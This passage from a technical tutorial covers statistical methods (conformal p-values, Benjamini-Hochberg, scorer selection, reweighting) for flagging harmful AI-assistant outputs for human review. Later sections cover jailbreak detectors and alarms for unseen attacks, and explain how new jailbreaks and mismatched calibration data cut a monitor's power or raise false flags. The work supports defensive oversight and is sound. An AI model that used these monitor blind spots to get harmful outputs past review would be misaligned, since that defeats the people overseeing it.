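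A team that named one of these five scorers in advance would have caught everything, with a false-flag rate of about 7 percent. Choosing among equally good scorers therefore reduces power without any benefit. The method helps when the scorers differ in quality and the team doesn't know which is best.

### Comparisons with random choice and splitting

Bai and Jin tested the method in the same eight simulations in which greedy selection exceeded its target share of false flags. They compared it with picking a scorer at random and with two methods that set aside some of the data for choosing the scorer. With homogeneous pruning, it had more power than every other valid method in every simulation and at every target tried. Heterogeneous pruning beat the random and data-splitting methods in the four simulations where the candidate scorers differed widely in quality, but Bai and Jin report no such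 consistent advantage among the 24 similar scores.

They also varied the calibration set from 50 to 1,000 points and the target from 0.2 to 0.5 in those four simulations with unequal candidates. The method outperformed random choice and splitting the calibration set in every setting, so keeping the calibration set whole gained more power than pruning lost. It also outperformed the valid alternatives on the five drug discovery datasets.

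Interesting items were common in these tests. In four of the drug datasets, a compound counted as desirable if its measured value was in the top 30 percent. When interesting items are common, BH's cutoff lies well down the ranking, where a single added output rarely changes which scorer wins. The experiments don't show how much power the method keeps when harmful outputs are rare and the cutoff lies near the top.

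Bai and Jin also prove that the loss of power disappears in large samples. Under the conditions in which greedy selection converges to the candidate that flags the most outputs in the long run, the probability that this candidate is selected in every trial also approaches 1. With homogeneous pruning, the method's power then approaches that candidate's power. Like the greedy result, this one is less reassuring when harm is rare.

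### Choosing by labelled accuracy

Most teams compare scorers on labelled data rather than by the length of the review queue, often using *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. The team has 201 × 199 pairs of one harmful and one benign output.

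The procedure below is derived from Bai and Jin's general theorem, but they did not test it. For each new output j, the team adds j to the benign outputs and recomputes every scorer's AUROC on 201 × 200 pairs. It then computes p(j) with the scorer that has the highest AUROC, k(j). It runs BH on the trial p-values under k(j) alone, with j's p-value set to zero, to get R(j), then applies the threshold and the pruning as before. The AUROC doesn't depend on which of the supposedly benign outputs is j, so the theorem applies and the false-flag rate is at most q. The team can use the labelled harmful outputs freely because they stay outside the pool.

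Recomputing AUROC takes almost no work. If A(k) is scorer k's AUROC on the original labels, and h(j, k) is the share of labelled harmful outputs that score above j, the new value is

A(j, k) = [199 × A(k) + h(j, k)] / 200

Suppose scorer 1 leads scorer 2. Adding j reverses their order only if

h(j, 2) − h(j, 1) > 199 × [A(1) − A(2)]

The left side can't exceed 1, so no single output can overturn a lead of more than 1/199, or about 0.005. If the lead is 0.003, the left side has to exceed 0.597. This happens if, for example, an output scores higher than 70 percent of the harmful outputs under scorer 1 but only 10 percent under scorer 2. The corrected method then uses scorer 2 to judge that output, even though scorer 1 is in the lead and gives the output a more alarming score.

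When no new output changes which scorer wins, every trial selects the scorer the team would have chosen without the correction. The p-values are then the same as the uncorrected ones, and the flags are too, because pruning removes nothing. For example, a team whose best scorer has an AUROC of 0.96 and whose next best has 0.94 would get the same review queue with or without the correction.

It doesn't follow that teams may skip the correction. The guarantee is an average over all the labelled sets and batches that might have turned up, including those with a close race. The corrected and uncorrected queues differ only when some new output changes the winner, so

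FDR without correction ≤ q + P(at least one new output changes the winner)

The team can't determine that probability from one labelled set in which the winner happened to be clear. The probability also depends on the criterion used to choose the scorer. When the criterion is the number of mistakes, a scorer with two mistakes on the 199 benign outputs beats one with three, but they tie if only the first scorer makes a mistake on j. AUROC is steadier because every benign output has the same small influence on it.

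AUROC has its own drawback when harm is rare, because it depends on the whole ranking, while BH may flag only outputs that score above every calibration output. The team could instead choose the scorer by the share of labelled harmful outputs that score above all 200 pooled outputs. This criterion is closer to how BH selects outputs, but a single high-scoring pooled output j can change it a great deal.

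Ziyi Liang, Matteo Sesia and Wenguang Sun used a rule of this kind in 2024 to choose among outlier detectors. As Huo and colleagues describe it, the rule adds the new output j to the benign outputs and keeps the detector with the largest gap between the median scores of the two labelled groups. Huo and colleagues object that a detector that separates the labelled examples well may not make the most discoveries at a bounded false-flag rate.

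### One winner for the whole batch

The team can avoid pruning if it treats all 1,000 new outputs as benign at once when choosing the scorer. Huo and colleagues propose a criterion close to AUROC for this purpose. It compares the labelled harmful outputs with the calibration and new outputs taken together, so the team would keep the scorer that most often ranks its 201 harmful outputs above the other 1,199. (Their printed formula counts the opposite comparisons, so the best scorer is the one with the lowest value.)

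This rule chooses one scorer for the whole batch, and swapping a benign new output with a calibration output doesn't change the choice. The proof for a fixed scorer relies on these two facts, so plain BH keeps its bound. However, the rule counts the harmful outputs in the batch as benign. If there are 10 among 1,199, they hardly affect the comparison, although they count slightly against a scorer that catches them. This is probably the simplest valid method for a team that wants to choose by labelled accuracy and expects few harmful outputs.

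AdaDetect, an outlier detection method that Ariane Marandon and colleagues published in 2024, also chooses one model for the whole batch and uses plain BH. It sets some benign examples aside as a temporary calibration set, merges the rest with the new examples, and chooses the model that flags the most examples in the merged set. Huo and colleagues point out that this uses up labelled examples and counts flags on known benign examples as well as on new examples.

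### Choosing among whole procedures

Huo and colleagues extend the same idea in Enhanced Conformal Testing (ECOT), which can select among complete testing procedures that build their scores differently. In its general form, ECOT repeats the selection for every ordering of the calibration outputs and j. With 200 outputs, the number of orderings has 375 digits. If each candidate's score already treats those outputs alike and all candidates share one calibration set, the calculation reduces to the trials described above.

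They tested the selection on five public outlier detection datasets, with 400 labelled normal items, 100 labelled outliers and a batch of 1,000 items, 50 of them outliers. The target was 0.10. One candidate was a two-class classifier, and the other two used one-class detectors, which learn what a single class looks like. All three candidates also trained on the calibration data, using symmetric methods. The results are averages over 500 runs with plain BH.

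| Dataset | False-flag rate after selection | Power after selection | Two-class classifier | One-class, with outlier labels | One-class, without outlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 6.7% | 71.0% | 72.9% | 35.5% | 1.7% |
| Satellite images | 8.8% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 90.2% | 16.0% |
| Shuttle | 7.3% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Forest cover | 7.9% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
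| Mammography | 6.2% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The last three columns give each candidate's power on its own. Power with selection was within four percentage points of the best candidate's on every dataset, and the false-flag rate stayed below the target. A team that had committed to the wrong candidate would have found almost no outliers on three of the five datasets. These conditions are closer to those of a review queue than the drug discovery tests were, though 5 percent of the items were outliers, and in four of the datasets the candidates differed so much in power that the choice was easy.

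An older method, AutoMS, makes the same kind of choice among novelty detectors, but without the correction. Yifan Zhang and four coauthors published it in 2022. It scores each known normal example with a detector trained on the other normal examples and uses those scores to estimate the score distribution of normal items. It then sets a threshold for each detector and keeps the detector with the most discoveries.

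The guarantee for AutoMS requires *stability*, meaning that leaving out one training example barely changes the detector, and enough data for the estimated score distributions to be close to the true ones. Under those conditions, the false discovery proportion is bounded with high probability, and the FDR meets its target in the limit of large samples. Huo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AutoMS, say that the FDR can substantially exceed its target in finite samples. The team has 199 benign labels and p-values that depend on the highest few scores, so a large-sample guarantee gives it little assurance.

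### What the team has to settle in advance

The candidate scorers must not depend on the benign calibration labels, which rules out a prompt that someone rewrote after reading the scorer's mistakes on benign outputs. The trial for j reruns the selection on a fixed list of scorers to find which would have won if j had been among the labelled outputs, but it can't determine what prompt the person would have written after reading j.

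A computer also has to be able to repeat the selection rule for every new output. If a manager reads the five queues and prefers the third, the team can't find out which one the manager would have preferred with j added. The ceiling of q/5 for each scorer does cover that kind of choice.

The team should write down the criterion, tie rule, target and type of pruning before it sees any scores. It should draw ξ once and record it, because redrawing until the queue looks long enough would undo the pruning. Running both the AUROC and flag-count rules and keeping the longer queue would again be greedy selection, this time among rules. To compare the two, the team can run each at 0.05, so that the bounds add up to 0.10.

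## Training the scorer on every label and still calibrating on them

Rerunning a selection rule for each new output works only with a list of finished scorers. A team may prefer to train its own scorer, such as a small classifier that learns how to weight the five candidates' scores. But training it on the calibration outputs makes the p-values too small, and setting aside half of the benign labels for training doubles the smallest possible review queue.

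Bai and Jin avoid this split with a method they call OptCS-Full, which puts the new outputs into the training data as well.

### Provisional labels and leave-one-out models

For the team, OptCS-Full has four steps:

1. Give each of the 1,000 new outputs a provisional label of benign.
2. Pool them with the 400 labelled outputs. The pool then has 201 examples labelled harmful and 1,199 labelled benign.
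3. For each new output and each benign calibration output, train a model on the other 1,399 examples and use it to score the one left out.
4. Compute p-values from these scores in the usual way and run BH at level q.

Bai and Jin state the method for p-values that use both kinds of label. Huo and colleagues prove that leave-one-out scores also work with p-values computed only from benign outputs, which is the version the team needs.

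A small example shows what the provisional labels do. Suppose each output is a single number. The training algorithm averages the outputs labelled benign, and an output's score is its distance from that average. Four benign outputs have the values A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and D = 4. One of these is new, with all four equally likely, and the other three are calibration outputs. The batch also contains a harmful output, E = 10.

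| New benign output | p-value after training on the three calibration outputs | p-value with provisional labels and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| C | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| D | 1/4 | 4/4 |

Training on the calibration outputs alone pulls the average towards them, so the new output gets the smallest p-value half the time instead of a quarter. With provisional labels, each of the four p-values occurs exactly once, as it should.

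The repair works because the training data no longer depend on which benign output is new. The model that scores A always trains on B, C, D and E, all labelled benign, so A scores 3.75 whether it is new or a calibration output. In the team's case, the scores of a benign new output and the 199 calibration outputs likewise don't depend on which of them is new, so the new one is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. Swapping it with a calibration output also leaves the scores of the other 999 new outputs unchanged. The rank proof for a fixed scorer therefore still applies, and plain BH keeps the false-flag rate at or below q without pruning.

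All this requires a training algorithm whose result does not depend on the order of its data. Bai and Jin note that shuffling the examples first makes any algorithm meet this requirement in the sense the proof needs. But a team could violate it by training on the labelled outputs before the new ones. It could also do so by giving provisional labels less weight than real ones, which is tempting because some provisional labels are wrong. A benign output would then influence the models less when it was new than when it was a calibration output. Weights may depend on the label, but not on whether a reviewer assigned it. Tuning by cross-validation is fine if every fit repeats it from scratch.

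### What the wrong labels cost

Harmful new outputs wrongly get a provisional benign label. As in the trials for finished scorers, this can reduce power, but the bound still holds because the wrong labels affect a benign new output and the calibration outputs in the same way. In the small example, E's benign label pulls the averages upwards and raises A's score from 2 to 3.75, so E stands out less. Leaving E out of the model that scores it reduces this effect. E then scores 7.5, instead of 6 under a single model trained on all five outputs.

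With enough data, the provisional labels need not change the ranking at all. Bai and Jin consider n labelled and m new items from the same source. In the pooled training data, the probability of a positive label (harmful, in the team's case) becomes

P(training label is harmful | x) = n/(n + m) × P(x is harmful)

The factor is the same for every x, so a model that learned these probabilities perfectly would rank the outputs as before. The team's labelled set contains far more harm than its traffic, so this formula doesn't apply directly, but a similar one does. Let r(x) be how many times more common x is among harmful outputs than among benign ones. If 10 of the new outputs are harmful and resemble the labelled harmful ones, then

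P(training label is harmful | x) = 201 r(x) / (211 r(x) + 1,189)

This also rises with r(x), so the ranking is again unchanged. The argument fails if the new harmful outputs are unlike the labelled ones. Suppose all 10 come from the same new jailbreak and read alike. The model that scores one of them has then trained on the other nine, near-copies labelled benign, because only the output being scored is left out.

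Real classifiers train on limited data, and the provisional labels make harmful examples scarce, here 201 out of 1,400. Bai and Jin *oversample* the harmful examples, repeating them until the two labels are about equally common. The team would use each one about six times. Oversampling doesn't correct the wrong labels, but in simulations it worked better overall than making no correction or deleting benign examples at random. Giving harmful examples more weight sometimes did better.

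Bai and Jin also tested OptCS-Full on large batches, using 200 labelled items and up to 500 new ones. The largest batch matches the team's ratio of 1,000 new items to 400 labelled ones. Power fell moderately as the batch grew, but so did the power of splitting the labels in half, and OptCS-Full still had more power. Between 40 and 80 percent of the items in these tests were positive, so a large share of the provisional labels were wrong, whereas 99 percent would be right in a batch with 1 percent harm.

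### Counting the model fits

OptCS-Full trains one model for each calibration output and one for each new output. Bai and Jin describe variants that need less or more computation, and a version called OptCS-Full-MSel that also chooses among K types of model.

| Variant | Number of fits | For the team |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everything, nothing left out | 1 | 1 |
| OptCS-Full | calibration + new | 1,199 |
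| New outputs in 10 groups, provisional labels from one group at a time | new + 10 × calibration | 2,990 |
| One provisional label at a time | new × (calibration + 1) | 200,000 |
| OptCS-Full-MSel, five types of model | 5 × (calibration + new) | 5,995 |
| OptCS-Full-MSel, nothing left out | 5 | 5 |

Using one provisional label at a time avoids nearly all the dilution, and this variant lost little power as the batch grew in the large-batch tests. Its proof requires pruning, but plain BH always kept the false discovery rate within its target in Bai and Jin's experiments.

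The one-fit variant keeps the bound because every calibration output and every new output is in the training data with a benign label. Its weakness is that it scores each harmful new output with a model trained to classify that output as benign. A classifier that memorised its training data would give all 1,199 benign-labelled outputs the same low score, and BH would flag nothing, which loses power but keeps the bound. By contrast, the memorising scorer described earlier, which was trained only on the labelled outputs, made BH flag the whole batch.

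OptCS-Full-MSel chooses among the K types of model with the same trials as for finished scorers, so it uses the pruning step again. In simulations with 500 labelled and 100 new items, it had more power than every way of splitting the labels that Bai and Jin tried. It also did better than training a randomly chosen type of model on all the labels, and better than using half the labels to choose the type and then running OptCS-Full on the rest.

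With simple linear models, 200 labelled items and 500 new ones, OptCS-Full-MSel took 87 seconds on a desktop processor. The variant that leaves nothing out took about a quarter of a second.

If fine-tuning a large guard model once took ten minutes, doing it 1,199 times would take more than eight days, and the team would have to repeat all the runs for every batch because the new outputs are part of the training data. The team could feasibly run the one-fit variant, but large models are also the most able to memorise 1,400 examples.

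A more practical choice is to leave the guard model unchanged and train a small classifier on fixed features of each output. These could be the scores of the five candidates, or the 14 category scores that Iris Content Guard returns. The models that produce the features must not have been trained on the calibration outputs. Otherwise the features of those outputs differ from those of new ones, and handling the last step carefully does not restore exchangeability.

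### The radiology test

Bai and Jin tested this arrangement on AI-written chest X-ray reports, the task from Conformal Alignment. They kept the report-writing model fixed and generated several reports for each image. They computed 12 features that measure how closely these reports agree. To predict from these features whether a report matched an expert's, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

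Bai and Jin had 400 labelled reports and selected from 100 new ones. OptCS-Full used all 400 for both training and calibration, while the standard method trained on 250 and calibrated on the other 150. Over 500 runs, OptCS-Full clearly had more power with each of the three classifiers, though they show the size of the gain only in graphs. In a run with 200 calibration reports and 500 new ones, OptCS-Full took a few minutes with shallow random forests and 30 to 40 seconds with support vector machines, another type of small classifier.

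OptCS-Full-MSel also beat splitting when it chose from lists of 12 and 15 candidates. It had slightly less power than OptCS-Full with the three classifiers. Bai and Jin attribute this to those three being nearly the best available, which left little to gain from choosing.

The experiment selects good reports for use, so it doesn't test the flagging of rare harm. It was also much less constrained by how small the p-values could get. With 400 calibration reports and a target of 0.10, BH could select as few as three reports out of 100, whereas the team's minimum is 50 outputs out of 1,000.

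### Other ways to let new outputs into training

AdaDetect, from *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022), needs only benign labels, so a team can use it when it has no harmful labels or doesn't trust the ones it has to resemble future harm. The method splits the benign labels into two parts and trains a classifier to tell the first part from a mixture of the second part and the new outputs. An output's score is the predicted probability that it belongs to the mixture. Harmful outputs occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores. In one illustration, the typical items are handwritten 4s, and the classifier has to pick out 9s mixed in with new 4s.

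Marandon and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier for this task also ranks the new outputs as well as any score can, even though most of the mixture is benign. A real classifier has to learn to distinguish the harmful outputs, which may be rare in the mixture. If the team kept 99 benign outputs for calibration, only 10 of the mixture's 1,099 outputs would be harmful.

*Full-conformal novelty detection*, by Junu Lee, Ilia Popov and Zhimei Ren, does not split the labels into training and calibration sets. As Huo and colleagues describe it, the method trains on all the benign labels and all the new outputs together, typically with a one-class detector. For their *integrative p-values*, Ziyi Liang, Matteo Sesia and Wenguang Sun instead train one detector on some of the benign labels and another on some of the harmful ones, and combine the two separately for each new output.

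Huo and colleagues built two methods that use more of the data. ECOT-bi trains one classifier to separate the labelled harmful outputs from the pooled labelled benign and new outputs. It is essentially the one-fit variant of OptCS-Full with benign-only p-values. ECOT-oc is a version of integrative p-values that keeps all the benign labels for calibration and also trains on the new outputs.

Yu Gui and three coauthors proposed a different method, ACS, in 2025. It starts with the calibration data hidden and reveals them step by step, and the models can train on the data revealed so far.

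| Method | Training data | Benign labels used for calibration | Outputs treated alike | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCS-Full | All labelled and new outputs except the one being scored | All | Calibration and new outputs | BH |
| ECOT-bi | All labelled and new outputs | All | Calibration and new outputs | BH |
| AdaDetect | Benign labels and new outputs | Part | Calibration and new outputs | BH |
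| Full-conformal novelty detection | Benign labels and new outputs | All | Calibration and new outputs | e-BH, equivalent here to BH |
| Integrative p-values | Part of the benign and harmful labels | Part | Calibration outputs and one new output | Conditional calibration |
| ECOT-oc | All benign labels, part of the harmful labels, new outputs | All | Calibration outputs and one new output | Conditional calibration |
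| ACS | Calibration data revealed so far | Those still hidden | Outputs still hidden | Its own stopping rule |

Bai and Jin compared OptCS-Full with AdaDetect, integrative p-values, full-conformal novelty detection and ACS, using 200 labelled items, up to 500 new ones and a target of 0.20. OptCS-Full had the most power in most settings, and in the simulations ACS did better than AdaDetect and integrative p-values. Bai and Jin suggest that ACS often stops while some labels are still hidden, so the model is never trained on them.

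Part of OptCS-Full's lead probably comes from its p-values, which use both interesting and uninteresting labelled items. When half of the new items are uninteresting, BH with p-values from uninteresting items alone holds the false discovery rate to half its target, so it selects fewer items than the target allows. The team can't use these mixed p-values, but it needs them less because nearly all of its new outputs are benign.

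### What full use of the labels gains when outliers are rare

Huo and colleagues ran simulations in which the items to be flagged were rarer. Each batch had 1,000 items, 5 percent of them outliers by default, and the labelled data had four normal items for every outlier. They set the target at 0.10, used random forests as two-class classifiers and isolation forests as one-class detectors, and ran each setting 500 times.

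In one design, items had 50 features, and outliers differed from normal items in the average value of five of them. Methods that used labelled outliers did much better than those that didn't. ECOT-bi and the procedure that selects among ECOT-bi, ECOT-oc and full-conformal novelty detection did best. A classifier trained on all the labelled outliers and part of the labelled normal items came next among the older methods. It had little power when labels were few, because splitting the normal items left too few for calibration.

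Huo and colleagues also varied the share of outliers in the batch. AdaDetect gained power as outliers became more common because the mixture then differed more from the normal items. Full-conformal novelty detection lost power because its detector trained on more outliers as if they were normal.

In another design, outliers differed from normal items mainly in how widely they were spread, which random forests handled poorly. Full-conformal novelty detection and ECOT-oc were the strongest single methods. Labelled outliers added almost nothing, and a very small set of them could reduce power. When Huo and colleagues raised the number of features to 1,000, labelled outliers became useful again if there were enough of them.

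The table gives a more direct comparison on the five outlier datasets described earlier. It shows the power of a two-class classifier that splits the normal labels alongside that of ECOT-bi, the two-class candidate on those datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier with split labels | ECOT-bi |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 21.0% | 72.9% |
| Satellite images | 57.2% | 86.2% |
| Shuttle | 92.3% | 98.8% |
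| Forest cover | 58.6% | 89.5% |
| Mammography | 6.0% | 17.0% |

ECOT-bi's false discovery rate stayed between 6.2 and 8.2 percent. Much of its advantage may come from calibrating on all 400 normal items, which lets BH flag as few as 25 items. Calibrating on half of them raises that minimum to 50, the number of outliers in the batch, so if the classifier misses even one outlier, BH can't flag anything without also flagging a normal item.

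AdaDetect found essentially no outliers on any of the five datasets, and integrative p-values found at most 0.6 percent. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labels and, for AdaDetect, to the rarity of outliers in the batch. ECOT-bi is therefore the better starting point for a team with a few hundred labels and rare harm, and it needs only one fit per batch. If a flexible classifier then flags almost nothing, a likely cause is that it memorised the provisional labels. The team can check this by running the leave-one-out version on labelled outputs kept out of both training and calibration.

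## Where red-team and audit data stop resembling the outputs under review

Every method so far, from splitting the labels to training on all of them, assumes that the 199 benign outputs in the calibration set are exchangeable with the benign outputs in the new batch. Choosing the scorer properly does not make that true. The team's labels come from testers who were trying to provoke harm, while its batches come from ordinary users. This difference can cause too many false flags or too few flags overall, depending on what has changed.

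### Too much harm in the labelled set

Half of the team's labelled outputs are harmful, compared with perhaps 1 in 100 in its traffic. This matters only if the team uses the mixed p-value, which equals the benign-only p-value multiplied by (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1). Shrinking every p-value by some factor has the same effect on BH as raising the target by that factor. So running BH at level q on mixed p-values is the same as running it on benign-only p-values at level

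q × (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1)

The theorem for a fixed scorer applies to that second run and gives

FDR ≤ q × (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) × m₀/m

which is roughly q times the benign share of the batch divided by the benign share of the labelled set. For the team, this is 0.10 × 401/200 × 0.99, or 0.198, almost twice the target. The mistake is tempting because it also halves the smallest possible queue, from 50 flags to 25.

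This is an upper limit, and some scorers stay well below it. Choi proves that no lower limit holds for every scorer, and tests how close actual false discovery rates come to the limit when 20 percent of the labelled items and 80 percent of the new ones are uninteresting. With a target of 10 percent, the limit is then 40 percent. A coarse score with eight possible values gave a false discovery rate of 30.4 percent, and a trained logistic regression gave 39.9 percent.

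If the testers were so successful that only 39 of the 400 labelled outputs were benign, no mixed p-value could exceed 40/401, which is just under 0.10, so BH would flag all 1,000 new outputs whatever their scores. If benign outputs are instead more common in the labelled set than in the batch, the bound on false flags still holds, but BH flags fewer outputs than it could.

The remedy, as before, is the benign-only p-value.

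### Benign outputs of a different kind

The benign-only p-value requires benign outputs in the labelled set to score like benign outputs in the traffic. Red-team data can violate this requirement in either direction. Testers ask about weapons and fraud, so even the assistant's acceptable replies may be full of alarming words. Ordinary outputs then rarely outscore those replies, and the team flags too few outputs. But many acceptable replies to attack prompts are short refusals, which a scorer may rate as very safe. A long, correct answer to a nurse's question about overdoses could then outscore all 199 benign labelled outputs, and the false-flag rate would rise.

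Choi deliberately produced both errors in an experiment with molecules. The task was to pick out the molecules that dissolve well in water from 2,000 new ones, about 80 percent of which dissolve poorly. For calibration, Choi used roughly 200 poorly soluble molecules, close to the team's 199. Choi sampled them either without bias or with a bias towards or away from oily molecules, which tend to dissolve badly and score low. Each cell below gives the false discovery rate, for which the target was 10 percent, and then the power.

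| Calibration data | Fair draw | Too many oily molecules | Too few oily molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing poorly soluble molecules only | 4.0% / 8.0% | 20.6% / 40.5% | 0.03% / 0.06% |
| The same, plus 100 random new labels | 7.8% / 15.6% | 17.7% / 35.2% | 1.9% / 3.8% |
| 100 random new labels alone | 3.4% / 6.9% | 3.4% / 7.1% | 3.9% / 8.6% |
| 500 random new labels alone | 7.7% / 14.7% | 7.3% / 13.9% | 7.7% / 16.1% |

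One tilt raised the false discovery rate to twice its target, and the other removed nearly all the power. Even 100 labels from a random sample of the new population kept the rate within its target in all three cases.

A small mismatch is enough to do damage. Let ε be the largest difference, over all sets of scores, between the probability that a benign output from the traffic scores in the set and the same probability for a benign output from the labelled set. If L is the smallest non-empty queue that BH can produce, Choi proves that

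FDR ≤ m₀/m × (q + ε × m/L)

because each false flag adds at most 1/L to the false discovery proportion. For the team, m/L is 1,000/50, or 20. An ε of 0.005, one benign output in 200, therefore doubles the bound to about 0.20. A sample of a few hundred outputs can't establish that ε is smaller than that.

Collecting more labels of the wrong kind makes the method more fragile because it allows shorter queues. In one of Choi's examples, there are 999 benign calibration items and 2,000 new items, so 20 items are enough to form a queue. Four-fifths of the new items are benign, and 1.5 percent of those benign items belong to a new kind that outscores everything in the calibration set. The scorer ranks every harmful item at the bottom. A typical batch contains about 24 items of the new kind, and the false discovery rate is at least 82 percent. For a review team, the new kind might be replies from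 a feature for nurses that the company launched last week.

The most dependable remedy is to calibrate on a random sample of the traffic itself. If the team labels 200 random outputs, it gets about 198 benign ones, and the smallest queue is 51 flags. It might also want to add the 199 benign outputs from red-teaming. Without any assumption about where those came from, Choi shows that pooling multiplies the bound by

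(199 + 198 + 1)/(198 + 1) = 2

Halving the target restores the guarantee, but the team then flags only outputs that it would have flagged using the random sample alone. So the team should use its benign red-team outputs to choose the scorer and leave them out of the calibration set, unless it has good reason to think that they score like ordinary benign outputs.

### Reweighting the calibration outputs

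A team that can't label new traffic may be able to reweight the labels it has. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, consider data in which some kinds of item are over-represented and others under-represented. They give each calibration item a weight w, which says how much more common items like it are in the new data than in the calibration data. Applied to benign outputs alone, with ties counted against flagging, their p-value is

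weighted p = (w of the new output + total w of benign calibration outputs scoring at least as high) / (w of the new output + total w of all benign calibration outputs)

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary benign-only p-value.

Suppose 159 of the team's 199 benign outputs are about sensitive subjects such as drugs or hacking and 40 are about everyday ones, but only a fifth of the benign outputs in the traffic are about sensitive subjects. A sensitive output then gets a weight of about 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and an everyday output about 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the 199 weights add up to 199.75. An everyday output that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets a p-value of 4/203.75, or 0.0196. This is nearly four times the usual minimum, because only 40 calibration outputs represent four-fifths of the benign traffic. A queue made up only of such outputs would need at least 197 flags.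 For a sensitive output, the smallest p-value falls to 0.25/200, or 0.00125, and 13 flags would be enough.

The method assumes *covariate shift*. This means that benign outputs on the same subject, the only feature used to set the weights here, have the same distribution in both data sets. If benign replies to testers differ from benign replies to users in some other way that affects the score, weighting by subject doesn't correct the resulting error. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of output that appears in the traffic but could never have appeared in the red-team data.

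Jin and Candès show that weights can also break the positive dependence that BH's proof relies on. With equal weights, a benign output gets a small p-value only because the calibration scores happen to be low, which makes the other p-values small too. With unequal weights, its p-value may instead be small because the calibration outputs that score above it happen to have small weights, and other p-values may then be larger. Their replacement for BH, *weighted conformalized selection*, runs a separate trial for each new output to set its threshold and then prunes the candidates. The same steps later made it possible to choose among finished scorers on the calibration data.

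In all their experiments, plain BH still kept the false discovery rate within its target. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proves that the rate can exceed the target. In a constructed case with 80 calibration items, eight new ones and a target of 0.10, it is 0.114. The case needs extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest, and no configuration in Lim's numerical searches went above 1.52 times the target. The proven limits are far looser. For 1,000 new items at a target of 0.10, they guarantee an excess below 30 percent only when the number of calibration items is at least about 380,000 times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. A team of this size that uses weights should therefore use weighted conformalized selection rather than rely on BH.

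Estimating the weights accurately is harder than running either procedure. In a test on the HIV screening data described earlier, Jin and Candès knew the weights exactly because they had created the bias themselves. A review team would have to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to tell benign red-team outputs from a sample of the traffic. This would require separate data, leaving fewer labels for calibration. If no estimated weight is wrong by more than a factor of γ, the false-flag rate is at most about γ² × q. Weights that are off by up to a factor of 1.5 raise the team's bound from 0.10 to 0.225.

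*Beyond Validity* (2026) compares estimated weights with exact ones on several datasets. Under the strongest linear shift, ignoring the shift gave a false discovery rate of about 2.5 times the target. Weighted conformalized selection gave 0.51 times the target with exact weights and 0.57 times with weights from a logistic regression. However, its power was only 11 percent, compared with 31 percent for the method that ignored the shift. Under a nonlinear shift, which a logistic regression can't represent properly, the average false discovery rate exceeded the target in 12 of 24 combinations of dataset and scorer, and in seven of those 12 the excess was too large to put down to chance. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of shift separates testers from users, so reviewing 200 random outputs is probably a better use of the team's time than modelling the difference.

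### Attacks that nobody has labelled

Attackers keep finding new ways around an assistant's safety rules, so red-team labels soon become outdated. With benign-only p-values, this doesn't raise the false-flag rate, because harmful outputs never enter the ranking. It does reduce power, and not only against the new attack. In the earlier batch, the scorer ranked all 60 harmful outputs above every benign one. If 15 of them now come from an attack that the scorer rates as harmless, only 45 still rank that high. BH needs 50 outputs above the whole calibration set, so at least five benign outputs must also score that high by chance. That happens in about four batches in ten. In the other six, the review queue is empty and the team misses all 60 harmful outputs.

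A guarantee about missed harm is less secure because it assumes that new attacks are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by calibrating Conf-Guard, their jailbreak detector, on ten attack strategies and testing it on three others. The guarantee still held with most of the underlying classifiers, but it occasionally failed, for example with LlamaPromptGuard-2. The shift was fairly mild, since all 13 strategies spread an attack over several turns and the same language model carried them all out. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the guarantee would hold against a completely new type of attack.

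A team might at least want to know when new attacks arrive. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents two alarms for this. Both test whether any single known attack method could have produced a whole stream of attack prompts. For each prompt, they measure how far the attacked model's internal state lies from the typical state for each known method. They then rank that distance among the distances for labelled prompts, which gives the prompt one conformal p-value per method.

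The first alarm, Persist-3, averages the evidence against each known method over the last ten prompts. It sounds if even the best-fitting method fits badly three times in a row. An alarm using a standard correction such as Bonferroni would sound whenever any known method fitted badly, and at least one nearly always does. The second alarm, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

Qian and colleagues used 11 attack methods and four open models, and held out each method in turn as the unknown one. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown method halfway through.

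| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to an unknown method detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| False alarms on switches between known methods | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on streams from one known method | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |

So the alarms are trustworthy when they sound, but Persist-3 misses just over half of the switches to an unknown method and SR-DKW misses about a third. Across the 11 methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance between the new method and the nearest known one. New attacks that look more like a known one inside the model are missed more often.

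Qian and colleagues replayed stored attacks and sent every prompt after an alarm to stricter review. With a defence called MTK, this raised the share of successful attacks that the system stopped from 39.7 percent to 47.1 percent with Persist-3 and 49.7 percent with SR-DKW, assuming that stricter review always works. These streams contained only attack prompts, but attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so a team would first have to separate them from everything else. An alarm would give the review team a reason to label some of the new prompts' outputs and measure power on them, but not to recalibrate, because the benign outputs haven't changed.

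### Many outputs from one conversation

Testers often try one prompt many times or continue one conversation for 20 turns, and they may label every reply. These replies resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent outputs. Suppose the team's 199 benign outputs came from only 40 prompts, and that replies to the same prompt always got the same score. A benign reply to a new prompt would outscore all 199 with probability 1/41, or 2.4 percent, instead of 0.5 percent. The p-values would be too small, and the false-flag rate could rise.

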